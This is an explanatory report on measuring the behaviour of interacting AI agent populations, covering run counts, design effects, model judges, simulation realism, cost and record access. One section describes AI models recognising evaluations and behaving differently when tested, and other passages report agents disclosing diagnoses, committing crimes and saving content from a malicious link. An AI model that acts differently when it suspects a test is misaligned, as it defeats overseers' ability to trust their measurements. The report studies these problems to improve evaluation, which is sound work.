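A minimum threshold is useful only if the evaluator knows how much a score might change in another run. When agents interact, how well the evaluator can estimate that change depends mainly on the number of population runs and much less on the number of agents in each.

### Why runs count and agents don't

Suppose an evaluator runs a population of 50 booking agents ten times, and the agents withhold diagnoses in 350 of the 500 choices (70%). The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if the choices were independent, but agents that read one another's requests influence one another and so tend to make similar choices within a run.

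The intra-class correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs:

ρ = V_between / (V_between + V_within).

If all agents in a run do the same thing but the runs differ, ρ is 1. The correlation makes an average less precise by a factor called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For B agents per run, it is approximately

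D = 1 + ρ(B − 1).

With ρ = 0.5 and B = 50, D is 25.5. The 500 choices carry as much information as 500/25.5, or about 20, independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √25.5, or about 5, from 4 points to 20.

Adding agents to the same ten runs would hardly help, because the effective number of choices can't exceed the number of runs divided by ρ. With 1,000 agents per run, the 10,000 choices would be equivalent to only about 20 independent ones. Twenty runs of 50 agents would produce 1,000 choices, equivalent to about 39 independent ones.

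The correlation is especially high when groups can settle into different states depending on how they start. In the earlier example of conformist booking agents, a group of 100 settled with either 99 or 6 agents withholding diagnoses. If half the runs end in each state, ρ is about 0.87, and ten runs with 1,000 agents in total provide less information than 12 independent choices.

The correlation between agents in the same run can be low. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The copies answered a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the discussion. The estimated correlation within runs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At the highest estimate, eight agents gave about as much information as four independent ones.

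Zheng and colleagues rightly conclude that each interacting population counts as one replicate, but their main evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They found that questionnaire answers shifted about 0.18 points more per personality trait with discussion than without it. However, agents can all change without becoming more alike, and about three quarters of the extra shift also appeared when agents made the same number of model calls alone.

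The safest procedure is to summarise each run as one number and calculate the uncertainty from those numbers, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends. The evaluator in the example would then use ten percentages instead of 500 choices. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a similar correction for groups of related test questions.

Repeated answers to the same question can add little independent information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, put 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times, with almost no randomness in the answers. Treating all 6,750 answers per model as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

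The runs also have to be independent, which they aren't if agents can find files from an earlier run, as some did in AISI's hacking test. Ten runs of one scenario provide little evidence about any other scenario, even if their average is precise.

### How many runs the studies used

Most population studies have used few runs. The table includes the second Emergence World experiment, in which each town ran only once, according to Inc. Russia. The last column applies the rule for zero events to whole runs, to show how high the true failure rate could still be if none of them failed.

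| Study | Agents per run | Runs per condition | Upper 95% limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, main examples | 50 | 25 | 11% |
| The same study, test of the theory | 50 | 10 | 26% |
| Magistrali and Shani, main tests | 12 | 4 to 8 | 53% to 31% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 8 | 3 to 8 | 63% to 31% |
| *Human Values Matter*, shares of agents with a value | 15 or 25 | 3 | 63% |
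| Second Emergence World experiment | 10 | 1 | 95% |

With three runs per condition, a two-sided exact permutation test cannot reach the usual 5% significance level. The test measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. There are 20 ways to assign six runs to two conditions of three. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, swapping the two conditions gives an equally large difference, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per condition there are 70 possible assignments, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

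Detecting a moderate change takes many runs. If an update raises the failure rate from 10% to 30%, an evaluator needs about 62 runs before the update and 62 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Agents that recognise a test

More runs reduce random error, but they don't help if agents behave differently when they know they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models records of chats and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

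Li and colleagues asked models directly, so these figures measure whether models can recognize a test, not how often they think about testing on their own. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. It may have recognized the test more often, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

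An agent that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it believes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of test awareness also changed its safety-relevant behaviour. OpenAI's training against scheming (covertly pursuing unauthorised goals) reduced covert behaviour but increased the models' awareness of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the tests.

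The error can be large when agents behave differently in tests they recognise. Suppose booking agents disclose diagnoses in 10% of real tasks but only 2% of the tests they recognise. If they recognise 80% of tests and treat the rest as real tasks, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, just over a third of the actual rate.

An agent that recognises it is being tested can also alert the others in its population. If each of 100 agents independently had a 9% chance of saying so, at least one almost certainly would. But copies of one model aren't independent, and nobody seems to have measured how such a remark spreads. An evaluator could start by searching the agents' messages for these remarks and comparing the agents' behaviour before and after them.

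The city could also mix logs from its simulation with logs of real bookings and ask the model behind the agents to identify which are which. If the model can easily tell them apart, good results from the simulation deserve less weight. Both sets of logs should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use record accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the record seemed.

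### Errors of model judges

Few evaluators can read every message from a long population run, so they usually use a language model to score the logs. How closely this judge agrees with people depends on the question. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, the judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of specific criteria in 100 logs. Corrected for chance, this is a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, kappa was at least 0.64 for each of four annotators. The judge was too lenient in 79 of the 148 disagreements and too strict in 69.

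Agreement was much lower in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), where GPT-5.4 judged suggestions for improving user interfaces. Its initial kappa was 0.40, with a false positive rate of 43%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to judge conservatively raised kappa to 0.48, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

Agreement among human experts was only 0.72, and the paper treats this figure as the highest agreement a judge can be expected to reach. Comparing the judge with 0.72 makes it look better, but disagreement among experts may also mean the question is too vague.

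Judges also make errors specific to agent logs. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists favoring longer logs, missing calls to tools that don't exist, and missing wrong values in a call. It tests a judge by deliberately damaging a good log and checking whether the judge prefers the original. The city could do this by changing one appointment number in a booking log.

A judge may also share the biases of the agents it scores. *Human Values Matter* acknowledges this risk, since it uses a GPT model to judge GPT agents. In *iOSWorld*, a Gemini judge matched human judgments of GPT agents slightly better than a GPT judge did. That comparison covered only 32 logs, but using a judge from another company is an easy precaution.

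If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the result. Let q be the share of messages that the judge flags, s the share of real breaches that it catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. The true share of breaches is then

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into its estimates and allows them to differ between types of output.

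When breaches are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated false-positive rate can greatly distort the corrected figure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages disclose a diagnosis, and the judge catches 95% of breaches but also flags 4% of harmless messages. It flags about 49 messages, and the formula correctly gives a breach rate of 1%. If the evaluator estimates the false-positive rate at 3% instead of 4%, the formula gives 2.1%, about twice the true rate. When breaches are this rare, it is better to have people read all 49 flagged messages, plus a random sample of the others to look for breaches that the judge missed.

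### Simulations that don't resemble deployment

Researchers who simulate human societies often accept weak evidence of realism. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on social simulation with language models relied mainly on whether the simulation was believable. It adds that researchers tend to confuse checking the agents with checking the simulation as a whole.

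Evaluators of AI populations have the advantage that they can put the actual agents into the simulation, but they still have to simulate everything around them. If the city gave all 100 booking agents equally fast simulated connections, the gap between the districts would disappear, and the city would approve a booking rule that fails in practice.

Simulated residents can match real statistics for each characteristic separately and still have unrealistic combinations of characteristics. *SocioVerse2* (2026) acknowledges that one of its sources of simulated residents matches real statistics for only one characteristic at a time. Suppose 40% of real residents are over 65, 40% have no internet access, and 35% are in both groups. A simulation that assigned the two characteristics independently would put only 16% of residents in both groups, leaving out more than half of the older residents without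 internet access.

One remedy is to compare the simulation's results with real data. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times and compared its activity, network structure, toxicity and repeated interactions with those in 30 separate 30-day periods on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Using many runs and periods shows whether a difference between the simulation and Voat is larger than the normal variation within either.

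The city could compare simulated waiting times with those of past months in the same way. Even if they match under the current booking rule, the simulation could still be wrong about a new rule, because it can produce accurate waiting times without modelling what causes them correctly. The city could check this by simulating an earlier rule change whose results it knows.

Simulated results can also depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) lists this as a source of uncertainty, along with cultural bias and random variation. If rewording the agents' instructions reverses the ranking of two booking systems, the city shouldn't use that test to choose between them.

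### A different mix of models

Results from one mix of models may not hold for another. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but did commit crimes in the mixed town of the first Emergence World experiment. Inc. Russia reports that some models showed the opposite pattern in the second experiment, committing dozens or even hundreds of harmful or undesirable acts a day among their own copies but almost none in the mixed town. Each town ran only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

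Mixing different models also doesn't reliably remove the harms that come from agents being too similar. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested such combinations in code generation, hiring and peer review, and the harms persisted in all three.

An evaluator can't test every mix of models, since there are 5,151 ways to divide 100 agents among just three. *Physics of Agents* (2026) suggests a possible shortcut. It studied a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fitted rules for how they change their opinions, and used those rules to predict the group's behaviour on new questions. But the mix and the network of contacts stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the rules would predict how a new mix behaves. For now, the city should test the mix it has and the ones it expects to have soon.

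### What should trigger a new test

Zeng and colleagues call for continuous, affordable assessment. The city can't afford to repeat every test every day, but it can decide in advance which changes require which tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Single-agent tests, then population runs |
| New harness, skills or instructions | Single-agent tests, then population runs |
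| Larger or smaller population | Population runs at the new size, from several starting positions |
| New mix of models | Population runs with the new mix |
| New rules, tools or ways to communicate | Population runs with all system indicators |
| Several months without any other change | Short population runs with copies of the agents' current memories |

The city needs to test the group again after an upgrade, because a model that is better at individual tasks won't necessarily preserve a good group score. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), groups of four agents shared a resource that had room for two. Groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and groups of smaller ones 53.8%, compared with 31.25% if each agent had tossed a coin. The prompts may also have given the groups different personalities, so model size may not be the cause of the difference.

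An agent's behaviour can change over time as it accumulates memories. In the second Emergence World experiment, the researchers sent agents links to a malicious page. According to Inc. Russia, agents in all seven towns that faced the attack recognised the danger and warned others. Some still saved the harmful content in long-term memory as useful technical information, and one tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. A test that starts with empty memories would miss this kind of delayed failure.

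### The cost of a population run

The number of agents is a poor guide to how much computation a run needs. An eight-agent run in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues took about 960 model calls, not counting the questionnaires. *SocioVerse2* needed about 275,000 calls for 15 steps with 19,235 agents, which is less than one call per agent per step, because it processes similar agents together. The second Emergence World experiment had about 80 agents but used more than 850,000 calls, or over 10,000 per agent. It processed nearly 50 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write.

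These differences determine which comparisons an evaluator can afford. Detecting the rise in failures from 10% to 30% would take 124 runs in total. That would require about 119,000 calls with runs like those of Zheng and colleagues, or about 13 million calls and 775 billion tokens with towns like those in Emergence World. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the comparison using towns would cost $775,000.

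Single-agent tests can reduce the number of expensive population runs. If an agent working alone already sends diagnoses to strangers, the developer can fix that before a population run. Passing such a test doesn't rule out failures in the population, but the results can show where to look for them. Magistrali and Shani found that when the evidence in a security alert was clear, groups settled close to what a lone agent preferred. The large differences appeared in borderline cases, so most population runs should test those cases.

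This shortcut is less safe for conformist models, which can stay with the majority's choice even when they have quite a strong preference for another. The evaluator can check for conformity by showing a lone agent invented records of other agents' choices. Testing six records 200 times each takes only 1,200 calls. A short population run is still a useful second step, because forecasts from undisturbed groups were more accurate in the one study that compared the two methods.

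Evaluators might also be able to stop some long runs early. Emergence AI reports that the differences between its first five towns were visible within the first week of the 15-day experiment. An evaluator could therefore run many populations for a few days, then continue those that look unusual and a random sample of the rest. The random sample should be included because early signs from five towns are weak evidence, and the memory failure above shows that some problems take time to appear.

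### Who can see enough to measure

An evaluator with enough money may still lack the necessary records. Suppose three firms supply the city's booking agents. Each firm can read its own agents' instructions, reasoning and messages. The company that carries the swap requests sees the messages between agents, but may not know which model wrote each one or what the recipient did with it. The clinics see every appointment but not how an agent got it.

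The access an indicator requires doesn't depend only on its level. The gap in waiting times is a system indicator, but the evaluator can calculate it from the clinics' register and the residents' districts. To calculate how often agents pass on a diagnosis from another agent, the evaluator has to join the logs of all three firms. Explaining why the agents did so would also require their instructions and perhaps their reasoning. The city can therefore monitor some outcomes continuously and request the more intrusive records only when an outcome looks wrong.

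Current rules and promises mostly concern one developer at a time. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies to consider when assessing the risks of the most advanced models. The code is addressed to model developers, so it makes no one responsible for testing a marketplace where agents from several companies interact.

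In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the two companies. These evaluators could examine a population of one company's agents far more closely than evaluators without that access can. They would still need other companies' records to study how Claude and GPT agents affect one another on a third company's platform.

Joining records from several companies also requires a way to recognise the same agent in each set. The American standards agency NIST is working on standards for AI agents, including how to identify them. A shared identifier would make it easier to trace a harmful message from one firm's agent to another's, but also to link residents' data across logs. The joined records should therefore go to an independent auditor, not to the competing firms.

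The city can set conditions when it buys or licenses booking agents, without waiting for general standards. It could require logs in a common format, a test environment that accepts agents from all three firms, and notice before any firm changes its model or harness. The contract should also settle who pays for repeated tests, because a firm that pays for its own has a reason to describe every update as too small to need testing.
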